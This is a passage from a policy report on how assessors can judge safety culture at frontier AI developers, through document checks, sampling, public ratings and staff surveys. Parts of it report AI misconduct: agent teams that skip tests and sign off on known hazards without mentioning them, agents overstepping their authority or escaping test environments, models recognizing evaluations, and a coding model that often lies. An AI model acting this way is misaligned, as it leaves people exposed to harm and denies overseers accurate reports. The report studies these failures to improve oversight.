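Safety culture usually describes people, but AI agents now do much of the work at frontier developers. At a company like Larkfield, one agent might find the fault in the filter, another might grade it, and a third might write the summary for the release committee. An assessor who examined only the human staff would miss most of this work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. It used five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided up the job, and the coders could not message one another.

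In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Software that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group of 100, and nobody else, would still have cost $1,445 per patient. The researchers ran most setups about 30 times and measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

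Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. An assessor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

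The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system as a whole, so they noticed the danger less often. When they did notice it, they were less likely to fix it. Some said another agent should deal with it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some signed off without mentioning it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. On the recommender task, they accounted for only 16%, and the result was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not assign them, so the figures don't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

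Some obvious remedies did not work reliably. Peer review among the agents did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only partially, and only with two of the models. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was also ineffective, although personal responsibility is one of the nine nuclear traits.

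The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases that teams caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. The combination helped less on the recommender, where one model still fell well short of single-agent behavior.

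The experiment was limited to Claude models, and Anthropic's fellowship program supported the work. The safety score in the sepsis task also rewards even excessive caution, since software that treated every patient would score 100%.

Giving a safety lead power over every file is also risky. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents overstepped their authority, so a developer should be wary of giving any agent broad powers just to fix the opposite problem. It may be safer to let the lead stop the work and alert a person. That person then has to act on the alert, which Anthropic's reviewers did not always do.

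Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because an assessor can give the same agent team the same job 30 times and change one instruction, but can't rerun Larkfield's launch week with a braver manager. The results may make the company look safer than it is if the model recognizes the test. They also go out of date quickly, because a developer can replace the model behind all its agents in an afternoon, whereas a company's human culture usually takes years to change. The assessor should record which model the agents were running and what permissions they had, and repeat this part of the assessment when either changes.

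### More than one way to be safe

Many engineers will object that a company can be safe in several ways and that a checklist rewards whichever way produces the most paperwork. One developer might have a formal release committee and immaculate minutes, while another has no committee but lets any senior engineer stop a launch with a chat message, as two did last year. Under a checklist that requires a committee, the first company would pass and the second would fail, though the second may well be safer. Paperwork also takes time that testers could spend testing.

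Those who use trait models reply that a trait describes a result and lets organizations choose how to achieve it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks organizations to foster the traits "as they apply to their organizational environments". It acknowledges that other traits may matter and says it did not develop the list for inspections. The EU code similarly recognizes "alternative means" that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

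This answers the objection to a crude checklist, but it also lets a company claim that whatever it already does is equivalent. An assessor can limit this by asking the company to name its alternative before the assessment starts, then requiring it, like every other company, to show an occasion when its approach worked under pressure. The company with the chat messages could do that easily, though the company with the minutes might find it harder.

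Brundage and colleagues want much more auditing of AI developers, but they also worry that it could become a "checkbox exercise". They warn that auditors can easily examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", and they want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect those criteria from gaming. An agency could publish its traits and indicators so that companies know what it expects, without revealing in advance which launch, weeks or log entries it will check. It should also be willing to drop an indicator if every developer passes it, including those that later have serious incidents.

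## Checking records of what the developer did

Reading the company's files is the easiest way for an assessor to apply a written standard, and it makes sense to do this before interviewing anyone. The team will then know which meetings to ask about, and staff will have had less time to settle on a shared account of them. Most of the files were also written before anyone expected an assessment, so people had less reason to make them look good.

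### Tracing one release

A good first step is to follow a single model release from the first safety test to the public announcement. The assessor should choose the release, preferably one that went out under pressure, and begin with the model that customers received. Developers often keep changing a model while testers work on it, so the version that passed may not be the one that shipped. An assessor can check this by comparing the two versions' checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anything in the file changes.

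Larkfield released its model on schedule that Thursday. Its file might look like this:

| Step | What Larkfield's safety framework requires | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Seven days of tests on the final version | Four days of tests; engineers changed the model again on Wednesday |
| Objections | Testers log and grade every safeguard failure | The Portuguese failure went from "serious" to "moderate" at 7:40 p.m. on Tuesday, with no reason given |
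| Exceptions | The head of safety may shorten tests "in exceptional circumstances" | The head of safety approved four days, the fourth such exception in five releases |
| Sign-off | The release committee reviews every open "serious" finding | All five members signed on Wednesday; their slides listed no "serious" findings |
| Changes | Engineers repair "serious" failures before launch | Engineers repaired the filter 19 days after launch |
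| Public account | The system card describes known weaknesses | The card mentions tests in 14 languages but not the failure in Portuguese |

The slides were accurate, and the head of safety had the authority to shorten the tests. The clearest breaches are Wednesday's untested change and the omission from the system card. The downgrade did more harm than either but complied with the framework, which does not require a reason for changing a grade. The downgrade would fail the earlier table's indicator that allows downgrades only for stated technical reasons. An assessor therefore has to compare each step with the agency's standard as well as the company's own.

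Published frameworks do not always specify these steps. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine covered when or how often the company evaluates its models, and seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The assessor also needs the version of the framework in force on the day of the decision, because companies often revise their frameworks.

The team should let the company correct mistakes before drawing conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits in general. Larkfield may produce a message from Tuesday evening in which an engineer showed that the Portuguese test was faulty, in which case it would have a record-keeping problem rather than a safety problem.

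### Signs of strain

One release might have been unusually bad, so the next job is to look for patterns across a year or two.

The corrective action record lists the problems found, who must fix each one, the deadline, and whether it was fixed. Counting overdue items is easy but can mislead, because a manager can keep an item from becoming overdue by extending its deadline. If Larkfield reports that 4% of its corrective actions are overdue, the assessor should recalculate the figure from the original deadlines. The assessor should also examine some closed items to see whether anyone repaired the fault or merely wrote a policy about it.

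Exceptions matter more when they repeat. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, described how NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the booster seals because earlier flights had come back safely. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Larkfield's four exceptions in five releases suggest that four days has become its real testing period. If the head of safety had a good reason each time, the company should change the rule and defend the new one.

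When a launch date slips in small steps, as Starliner's did, the assessor can list the tests that staff proposed but dropped because they would not fit before the next date. Automation may let testers do in two days what used to take ten, so comparing the number of attacks tried or the hours human experts spent is more informative than counting days of testing.

Too few safety staff usually leave for the number of departures to prove much. If 10% of technical staff leave in a normal year, a safety team of 20 will lose two people on average, and four or more about 13% of the time by chance alone. Four departures in a year are therefore weak evidence of a problem, but they are much stronger evidence if all four people had objected to the same launch.

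Reassigned computing time is easier to interpret, because somebody had to approve the change. The assessor can find out who approved it and whether the safety staff agreed.

These signs often have a common cause. A single rushed launch can produce exceptions, short tests and lost computing time in the same month, so an assessor who finds all three shouldn't count them as three independent pieces of evidence. A record with no exceptions can also be a bad sign, because the company might not be writing them down.

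### How many records to read

A large developer makes thousands of small safety decisions a year, and the team can read only some of them. Suppose 5% of Larkfield's decisions about severity grades broke its rules. The chance that a random sample of 59 of these decisions contains no violations is 0.95^59, or slightly under 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

For any other violation rate p, the sample needed for the same 95% chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. That is 29 decisions if 10% broke the rules and 299 if 1% did. The formula slightly overestimates the sample needed when the list is short. If Larkfield had made only 200 decisions and ten broke the rules, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time.

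Finding no violations in 59 decisions does not show that Larkfield follows its rules. A company that broke its rules 1% of the time would pass this check more than half the time, and even one violation could be disastrous if it involved a dangerous model. The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognizes every violation. If a company broke its rules 5% of the time and the assessor recognized only half of the violations, the chance of finding one would fall from 95% to about 78%.

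Violations probably cluster, so it makes sense for the assessor to draw one sample from launch weeks and another from the rest of the year. Suppose launch weeks account for a tenth of the decisions and all of the violations, and half of the launch-week decisions broke the rules. A random sample of five decisions from those weeks would have about a 97% chance of including a violation.

The team should read the file for every major release instead of a sample, because major releases are few and important. If a developer makes twelve a year and one goes badly wrong, a random sample of six has an even chance of missing it.

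This arithmetic requires every decision to have the same chance of selection, so it fails if Larkfield picks the sample. The bad decisions may then have no chance of being selected, and picking 5,000 decisions instead of 59 would not help. This can happen without any dishonesty, because staff asked for examples will naturally send the ones with complete paperwork, which are likely to be the decisions people made carefully.

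Random sampling doesn't help if the list leaves out relevant cases. If Larkfield let the assessor sample freely from the release committee's cases, the Portuguese failure would never turn up, because it never reached the committee. The team needs the original log, with findings of every grade. It can test whether the log is complete by taking some failures from the test software's raw output and checking that each has an entry. Larkfield should also hand over a fixed copy of the list before the assessor generates the random numbers.

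Even a subpoena may produce only some of the relevant records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging among other things that the company had broken its own internal policies. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says it received mostly public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If they are accurate, its investigators know roughly how many incidents there were but can't tell whether the ones they have read about are typical.

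### Two public ratings

Outsiders without internal access have graded developers on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, covers nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators.

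Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, the area closest to organizational capability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI got a C, and four of the nine companies failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly and let customers build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but a company that releases its models openly can still have a whistleblower policy.

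Some of the indicators also have little to do with whether a company can work safely. One is whether the company endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much these two counted.

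The nonprofit SaferAI rates only developers' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could improve a lot without devising new measures. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

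SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can easily dispute them. But the scores measure whether a framework describes a process, and a company could score well even if the process is badly designed. Anthropic's score is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

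The two ratings differ on Meta, which SaferAI put one point ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute put well behind. Both could be right, because they measure different things. Where the ratings agree, they confirm each other less than they seem to, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks. A government could use both ratings to decide what to ask for, but it would still need to check the files.

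### Promises that companies missed or rewrote

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks whether developers keep their safety commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its findings on four companies. The companies dispute most of the findings, and checking their records could settle several of the disputes.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Midas says that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators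 thought the wording was clear. An assessor would check when OpenAI adopted its interpretation, looking for a memo from before the launch as evidence that somebody had considered the question, since a memo written after the complaint would look like an excuse.

xAI set a limit on how often a model could lie on a test called MASK. A model that lied more than half the time could not be deployed. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models do. The release file should show whether anyone at xAI invoked this exemption before the launch.

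Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Midas suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which an assessor could check in minutes using checksums.

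According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The version released in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company can do that, so the clarification gives an assessor nothing to check. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

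Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. If he is right, a strict rule can bias the evidence used to decide whether it applies. A government that holds companies to firm thresholds should therefore pay special attention to results just below them.

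A company may have good reasons to revise a policy, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for each. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. An assessor can also compare the date of each revision with the test results the company had at the time. Raising a threshold a week after a model crosses it is more worrying than raising it when no model has recently done so.

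Some developers now have two frameworks. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that was much thinner than its voluntary policy. An auditor who checked Anthropic only against that document would probably find that it had complied. Gallagher thinks this is because the document is so easy to satisfy.

### What a missing document means

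OpenAI also has two frameworks, which has led to a dispute about paperwork that may or may not reflect a disagreement about safety. In May 2026 it published the framework that California requires, which commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given no tiers for its next three major releases, up to and including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish evaluations of these models, remained the foundation of its approach. Midas replies that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control.

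The missing tiers might break the law, which a court would have to decide. They are much weaker evidence about how OpenAI works, because the company may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, covered the same risks under other headings, or never assessed loss of control. An assessor could find out which is true by asking for the internal assessments and checking whether they predate each release. If OpenAI had no such assessment, that would be a serious finding, especially as its models escaped from a test environment in July.

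Publication can also make a developer look less safe than competitors that disclose less. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious item in the report. It was a bad lapse, but outsiders know about it because Anthropic reported it. A competitor with the same gap and no report would look safer. An assessor should check whether every developer applies such filters to contractors' chats.

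### Searching messages and logs with AI

Much of the evidence about a release is in chat messages and the logs of AI agents, and a team of ten people could never read it all. A language model could compare every tester's report with the slides that went to the release committee and list the caveats missing from the slides. It could also find messages that a keyword search would miss. If Larkfield's manager typed the question about whether "serious" was a bit strong, a search for "downgrade" would not find it.

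For decades, lawyers have measured how well people and software search large sets of documents. In a lawsuit that David Blair and M. E. Maron studied in 1985, keyword searches found about 20% of the relevant documents, though the lawyers believed they had found at least 75%. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared human reviewers with the best software-assisted reviews in a research competition. On average, the software-assisted reviews found about 77% of the relevant documents and the humans found about 59%.

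Today's models are far better at reading than earlier ones, but recognizing pressure on a colleague is harder than recognizing a document about a known topic. Nobody appears to have published error rates for recognizing such pressure at an AI developer. A search can also fail because it does not cover the right files, as happened at Anthropic in 2026, when AI agents missed a set of test transcripts that later led the company to a fourth incident.

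False alarms are a problem even for an accurate search. Suppose Larkfield has a million messages, 200 of which show someone pressing for a lower grade, and a model catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 180 real cases and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right. People would have to read all the flagged messages or narrow them down with a second, more careful search. The team can estimate how much the search misses by testing it on cases already known from other records. The team should also avoid relying on the developer's own model to search for the developer's mistakes.

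A search like this covers the private remarks of thousands of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. EU data protection law requires such processing to be necessary and proportionate. Even where the law is looser, a broad search could frighten staff whom the assessor needs to speak candidly. The team should limit the search to named launches and work channels, leave out medical matters and whistleblower reports, and log every query. Managers must not see the results or keep the tool, since they could use either to find out who has criticized them.

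People will also take sensitive conversations elsewhere if they know somebody is reading them. Since 2021, US regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because staff discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones instead of in channels the firms archived. In 2023, a federal judge in an antitrust case found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats, many of which were automatically deleted after 24 hours. Google maintained that it had taken reasonable steps to keep evidence.

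A government can require developers to keep messages about releases for a fixed period, but it can't stop managers from discussing a release in person and leaving no record. Assessors can still look for gaps in the messages. If a busy launch channel has no messages from the afternoon of the decision, they can ask staff what happened then.

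## Surveying the developer's staff

Larkfield's log shows that one tester lowered a grade, but not how many colleagues would have done the same. Assessors can survey everyone about this within a week at little cost. Regulators, accident investigators and companies have used safety climate surveys for decades, though some of those surveys have been badly misleading.

### Writing the questions

A climate survey is a list of statements, called items. Staff mark how much they agree with each one, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. A "don't know" option helps because people who have never worked on a launch will otherwise guess when an item is about launches.

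Good survey items are hard to write. For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed workers at nearly every US nuclear plant. They started with 110 items and dropped 50. Workers had too often left some blank or answered "do not know", some had little connection to the other items, and some repeated each other. The remaining 60 formed nine scales, each a group of items that measure the same thing.

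The table adapts four items from that survey, and one from a 2006 survey of BP's refineries, for an AI developer.

| What the item measures | Original item, some shortened | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Nuclear safety takes priority over production goals | In the last launch I worked on, we finished every planned safety test before release |
| Willingness to raise concerns | I am not afraid to report my mistakes to my supervisor | If I misconfigured a test environment, I would report it the same day |
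| Management commitment | People here routinely get rewards for reporting safety issues | I know someone who reported a problem before a launch and still gets good projects |
| Decision-making | Decisions here reflect a conservative approach to nuclear safety | When test results are unclear, my team assumes the model has the dangerous ability |
| Reporting | Workers don't bother to report minor incidents or near misses | People on my team don't bother to log an AI agent's odd behavior if nothing broke |

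Agreeing with the last item is a bad sign. A few items like this help the assessor spot people who ticked "agree" for every item.

Several of the new versions ask about past events, because people tend to agree with statements that flatter them. The nuclear survey included the item "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Responses on that item's scale averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection to how well plants performed. Almost everyone at an AI developer would also agree that safety is their responsibility.

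### Reliability and agreement

An assessor first needs to know whether the items in a scale correlate with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1. If a scale has k items with an average correlation of r between them, its standardized alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.7.

Alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, a three-item scale has an alpha of 0.75 and a twenty-item scale has 0.95. In the nuclear survey, the three-item scale on personal responsibility had an alpha of 0.77, and the twenty-item scale on management commitment had 0.96. A high alpha also doesn't show that staff are right. If everyone at Larkfield wrongly believes that the release committee sees all serious failures, their answers will still be consistent.

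People in the same group must also give similar answers for the group's average to describe something they have in common. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between groups. The statistics that Morrow and colleagues published imply a figure of about 0.06 for the overall score, meaning that about 6% of the variation was between plants and the rest was between people at the same plant.

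The average of many people's answers can still be reliable when individuals vary this much. For n respondents and an intraclass correlation of c, the reliability of a group's average is nc / (1 + (n − 1)c). The nuclear plants averaged 46 respondents each, which gives a reliability of about 0.73. With ten respondents it falls to about 0.37, so differences between the averages would be mostly noise. Teams within an AI company may differ more than nuclear plants do, which would make their averages more reliable, but an assessor should still be cautious about ranking teams of ten by their scores.

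The spread of answers can be more useful than the average. If half a team strongly agrees that it can delay a launch and half strongly disagrees, the average is a neutral 4 out of 7. The assessor should then find out what separates the two halves, which is often rank.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

After the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA hired the consulting firm BST to measure its culture and help change it. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) describes a survey sent to every NASA employee and to staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but not to other contractors. The survey had 11 scales and about 30 extra questions, some about problems the accident board had identified. The response rate was 45.2% among NASA's own employees but only 14.4% at the laboratory.

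BST compared the scores with those of 222 other organizations. NASA was at the 98th percentile for willingness to speak up to a coworker about safety, but only at the 62nd for communication about safety up the hierarchy and the 46th for whether staff felt the organization cared about them. A single overall score would have hidden this pattern of engineers talking frankly to each other but less easily to managers, which is roughly what one would expect from the accident board's findings.

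Executives rated some things more favorably than staff without management duties did. On the five-point scale, executives gave safety climate 4.21 and staff gave it 3.89. For organizational support, the figures were 3.82 and 3.07. But executives gave a lower rating than staff, 3.72 compared with 4.08, on whether employees report incidents and deviations. Either executives underestimated how well employees report or staff overestimated it, and the survey results can't show which.

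More than half the workforce did not respond, so BST ran two tests for bias. It compared the respondents' demographics with those of the whole workforce and found them similar. It also compared the first 10% of responses with the last 10%, since people who need several reminders may resemble those who never answer. The only significant difference was that the early group rated management's credibility slightly lower.

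These tests are sensible, but they can't rule out the most important bias, which is that frightened staff may not respond. A frightened engineer may be the same age and have the same job as a relaxed one, and people who respond late may differ from those who never respond. BST found a better clue in the 2.6% of respondents who wouldn't identify their unit. Their scores were 0.25 points lower on average, and 0.41 lower on management's credibility. BST inferred that they may have feared consequences, and that others with the same fear may not have responded.

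BST also interviewed more than 120 people. According to the trade magazine ISHN, they described obstacles to speaking up, which makes the survey's low score for upward communication more believable. But BST was measuring the culture a year after a disaster, when NASA's staff had been reading about the agency's failures. It also had a contract to help fix whatever problems it found. A government should hire one firm to assess an AI developer and another to advise the developer on fixing problems.

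### BP's refineries

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, then surveyed employees and contractors at all five of BP's US refineries. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) responded.

To get that response rate, the panel had teams spend two weeks at the refineries, hold sessions where workers could fill in the survey on paper, and show a video in which the head of the steelworkers' union encouraged them to take part. The panel promised in the instructions that nobody would try to identify respondents or produce results for any group of fewer than 15. An AI developer's staff are unlikely to need paper forms, but encouragement from someone other than their managers might help.

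The panel also thought that 60% or 75% positive answers, which might please managers in an ordinary workplace survey, was far too lenient a standard for questions about catastrophic accidents. It wanted BP to look harder at any item on which negative answers approached 20%, and especially at those above 25%, though it said that no percentage could prove a culture strong or weak. It had no other company or earlier year to compare the results with, because nobody had used its questionnaire before.

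The panel treated the answers as evidence of what people believed, not as facts about the refineries. It focused on workers whose jobs probably exposed them to the hazards, since an accountant may have little idea how operators treat alarms. A survey of an AI developer could likewise report separately the answers of staff who train, test, secure and release models.

Surveys can also do harm if someone misreports the results. The Independent describes a 2004 report in which consultants told workers at BP's Toledo refinery that safety was "No 1". The Baker panel found that this was plainly untrue. The report only made the workers more cynical. Workers who have had that experience are unlikely to answer the next questionnaire carefully.

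Consultants had given BP the results of a better survey in January 2005, two months before the explosion. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that workers ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest. The warning was correct, but BP didn't act on it in time.

### Whether scores predict performance

The nuclear study is one of the best tests of whether climate scores correlate with other measures. In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers, about 100 per site, to take the survey. They received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, which were 97% of all sites. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspection findings and workers' complaints to the regulator.

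Higher survey scores generally went with fewer problems. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 performance measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. These correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, which means the survey score shared between 7% and 20% of its variation with each of those measures.

The correlation between survey scores and unplanned shutdowns in 2010 was −0.37. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant in the lower half of survey scores would have about a 62% chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns. An inspector who relied on the survey alone would do better than chance but would still often visit the wrong plant. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to −0.57.

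One of the most useful scales measured questioning attitude, meaning whether staff notice and report conditions that could affect safety. Plants that scored badly on it had more complaints to the regulator in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. The overall score had no significant connection with workplace injuries in either year. This doesn't count much against the survey, because falls and cuts have different causes from reactor problems, but a low injury rate would have been a poor indicator of nuclear safety culture.

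Morrow and colleagues caution that their results don't establish cause and may not apply to other industries. None of the plants had a meltdown, so the study shows a connection only with relatively small problems. It also tested many combinations of scales and measures, some of which would look significant by chance. An older Brookhaven National Laboratory study, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, was less encouraging. At the one plant it covered, a safety culture scale failed to distinguish groups that the researchers expected to differ.

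Studies that pool results from many workplaces find links of similar size. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organization's climate and its safety outcomes across six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between climate and later injuries across 11 studies.

Beus and colleagues also found that injuries predicted climate scores better than climate scores predicted injuries. This makes sense, because staff learn something about their employer from an accident. A correlation between the two may therefore partly reflect workers' reactions to past accidents. The nuclear survey took place halfway through 2010, so some of that year's shutdowns happened before staff answered it. The 2011 results avoid this problem, although a plant with lasting troubles would do badly on every measure in both years.

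Clarke's earlier review (2006) is more favorable to surveys. It found a stronger link between climate and accidents in six studies that measured climate before counting accidents (0.35) than in 25 that counted past accidents (0.22), though six studies is not many.

An accident can also raise scores. NASA's Shuttle and space station staff rated upward communication relatively highly in 2004, which BST thought might be because managers had paid attention to it since Columbia. A survey of Anthropic or OpenAI staff soon after the 2026 incidents could have produced unusually low scores from shaken staff, or unusually high ones from staff who had just seen managers take the problem seriously. The assessor should ask for earlier surveys and compare answers to the same questions.

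It may be impossible to repeat the nuclear study for frontier AI. There are only about five leading developers, so the correlation between their survey scores and their safety records would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers could instead compare teams within companies, if the companies allowed it.

### Favorable surveys before two blowouts

In November 2004, Statoil lost control of a well beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. Gas rose through the sea around the platform, and a spark could have caused a catastrophe. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) blames a culture of optimizing business performance that had spread to safety-critical work, and credits the crew's imagination with saving the platform.

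Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, the year before the blowout. *Assessing safety culture* (Antonsen, 2009) compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had given a favorable picture, but the investigators found serious failures in how people had planned the work and managed its risks.

The survey may have been right about the crew. People who could improvise an escape from a blowout may well have trusted each other and cared about safety, as they told the researchers. But they couldn't report weaknesses they hadn't noticed, or weaknesses in decisions other people made onshore.

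The Deepwater Horizon survey had a similar blind spot. Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, commissioned a review of its safety culture after four fatal incidents. Reviewers surveyed the rig from March 12 to 16, 2010. On April 20 the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes reviewers who found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action if the problem could be fixed on the rig. But the crew felt they had little influence over Transocean's divisional or corporate managers. They also judged safety by the number of injuries that caused lost working time, which is a poor indicator of the chance of a blowout.

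The same review contained clearer warnings. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the national commission on the disaster, notes that 46% of crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there weren't always enough people to do the work safely. The reviewers also wrote that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know".

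Almost everyone felt able to speak up, but 46% thought that some colleagues were afraid to. The wording probably explains some of the difference, because people find it easier to attribute fear to others than to admit it. Respondents could also answer "yes" to the second question if they thought only a few colleagues were afraid. An assessor should ask both questions and report the worse result clearly, even if the overall summary is positive. By the Baker panel's standard, the 46% result would have required urgent attention.

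Transocean may not have had time to give it. The summary report is dated July 2, ten weeks after the explosion. Other evidence was available sooner. British inspectors had visited four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009, and SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that they found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Those were different rigs with different crews, so the surveys and the inspectors could both have been right.

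Some culture assessments may be worse than useless. A popular method places an organization on a ladder that runs from careless to excellent. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, report that a higher position was associated with worse outcomes. Better organizations may simply record more of their incidents, but a government shouldn't reward an AI developer for a higher position until somebody has checked whether that explains the result.

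### What defenders of surveys reply

Snorre Alpha and Deepwater Horizon are selected cases, so they can't show how often surveys mislead. Researchers go back to old surveys after a blowout, but few write about a favorable survey on a platform where nothing went wrong. The nuclear study included almost every plant and found a modest connection between survey results and safety.

Investigators are also biased, because they know that something went wrong and look for faults. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that blaming "culture" can end the search for causes too early. If an investigation and a survey disagree, either could be wrong. But there was gas under Snorre Alpha, and nothing in the survey suggested it.

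Another defense of surveys is that they are useful mainly for the conversations they start. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear plant department that used its survey to begin an inquiry into an apparent culture problem. The National Academies concede that safety culture is an imperfect concept but argue that assessing it directs attention to how everyone from leaders to front-line workers thinks, feels and acts.

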